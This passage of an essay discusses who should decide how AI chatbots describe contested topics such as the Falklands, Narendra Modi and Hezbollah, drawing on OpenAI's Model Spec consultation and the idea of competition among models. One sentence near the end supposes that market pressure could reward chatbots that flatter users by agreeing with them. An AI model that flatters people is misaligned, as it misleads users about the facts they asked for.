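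This method suits general rules better than particular disputes. A statement such as "the AI should present both sides" might appeal to both groups, but a statement about who owns Crimea would probably divide them and be excluded. Excluding it would protect the smaller group from a rule it rejects but leave the model without guidance on what to answer. The participants were also 1,002 Americans, who have no obvious right to decide how a chatbot describes Kashmir.

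A later OpenAI trial asked about 1,000 English readers in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, to rank four possible answers to each of at least five prompts. A model then ranked the same answers according to the *Model Spec*, and its rankings matched the participants' about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

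OpenAI consulted the public on the *Model Spec* but kept the final say. In internal reviews, its staff agreed to make some changes, postponed others and turned down the rest. The researchers didn't check the final proposals with the participants. One reason for keeping control was the risk that a rule people liked in individual examples could allow political manipulation on a large scale. But a government could use similar reasoning to justify ignoring a consultation.

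### The Falklands, Narendra Modi and Hezbollah

Three examples show how far each claim to the final say extends. Britain governs the Falkland Islands, which Argentina claims. Narendra Modi is a living politician with fierce admirers and critics. Hezbollah, a Lebanese party with its own armed force, is on some countries' terrorist lists but not others'.

Subjects have the best claim to the final say over what they are called. The islanders call their home the Falkland Islands, so an English answer can reasonably do the same and add that Argentina calls it the Malvinas. The UN writes "Falkland Islands (Malvinas)". Modi accepted the description "Hindu nationalist" in a 2013 interview, so a model can use it without taking his critics' side. Hezbollah's own name is uncontroversial, but its members also call their movement "the resistance". Using that as a neutral term would endorse their cause,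 so a model has to stop deferring to the subject when a name implies a judgement of merit.

On questions of fact, evidence should count for more than any party's claims. In a 2013 referendum, Falkland Islanders voted by 1,513 to 3 to remain a British territory. Argentina's government says the vote has no bearing on sovereignty, but that is no reason to leave out the count. Narendra Modi was chief minister of Gujarat in 2002, when riots there killed more than 1,000 people, most of them Muslims. In 2020 a UN-backed tribunal convicted a Hezbollah member over the 2005 assassination of Rafik Hariri, a former Lebanese prime minister, but found no evidence that the group's leaders were involved. An answer that gave only one of the tribunal's findings would be accurate but misleading.

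For legal status, a model should report what each competent body has decided and name that body. No international court has ruled on sovereignty over the Falklands. India's Supreme Court upheld in 2022 an investigation that found no grounds to prosecute Modi over the riots. The United States lists the whole of Hezbollah as a terrorist organisation, while the European Union listed only its military wing in 2013. Naim Qassem, then Hezbollah's deputy leader, had denied that it has a separate military wing. Adopting Hezbollah's account of its own structure would mean rejecting the distinction on which the EU based its listing. A model can avoid this by attributing the listing to the EU and the denial to Qassem.

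No candidate for the final say has the authority to settle questions of value for everyone else, such as whether the Falkland Islanders' wishes should outweigh Argentina's historical claim, whether Modi bears moral responsibility for the 2002 Gujarat riots, or whether Hezbollah's fight is legitimate. A model's answer can include who holds each view and why.

Any single decision-maker would handle at least one of the three cases badly. If subjects had the final say, Modi's office could leave out the 2002 Gujarat riots. If governments did, the description of Hezbollah would vary from country to country. Scholars would do best overall, but they can't add an organisation to a sanctions list or remove it.

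Dividing the work still leaves two decisions. One is which sense of "terrorist" a question is about, since the word can be a legal listing, a factual description of attacks on civilians and a moral condemnation all at once. The other is how much of a short answer about Modi should deal with the 2002 Gujarat riots. Wikipedia's rule of due weight is the most workable guide to emphasis, though its results depend on which sources count. In practice the developer makes both decisions, unless the user asks for something specific. This is a good reason for developers to publish their rules and for outsiders to test whether the models follow them.

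### Competition among models

Perhaps nobody needs the final say if people can choose among models that disagree. In 1919 the US Supreme Court justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that the best test of truth is whether an idea can win acceptance in the market. On this view, the differences between Grok, Claude and DeepSeek are a safeguard, because no company or government can impose one account of Taiwan on everybody. Rival models also make slant easier to detect, because people can compare their answers, as Russia Matters did with five chatbots.

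Competition does little to correct errors that competitors share. Developers train their models on much of the same web text, and their chatbots often cite the same encyclopedias. The eight models that Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested all missed some of the same viewpoints. Customers may also prefer a chatbot that agrees with them, in which case the market would reward flattery. A correct answer from Gemini also doesn't help Holmen if his neighbour gets a false one from ChatGPT.

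OpenAI has suggested that a company might one day offer several default versions of its rules, each reflecting a different set of values. This would give users of a single product some of the variety of a market, but the company would still decide which versions to offer. Competition between companies prevents any one firm from controlling the range of choices, but it only helps people who have access to rival products. In mainland China, every major chatbot must follow the same content rules, so a user who compares four of them may find that they all decline the same question.
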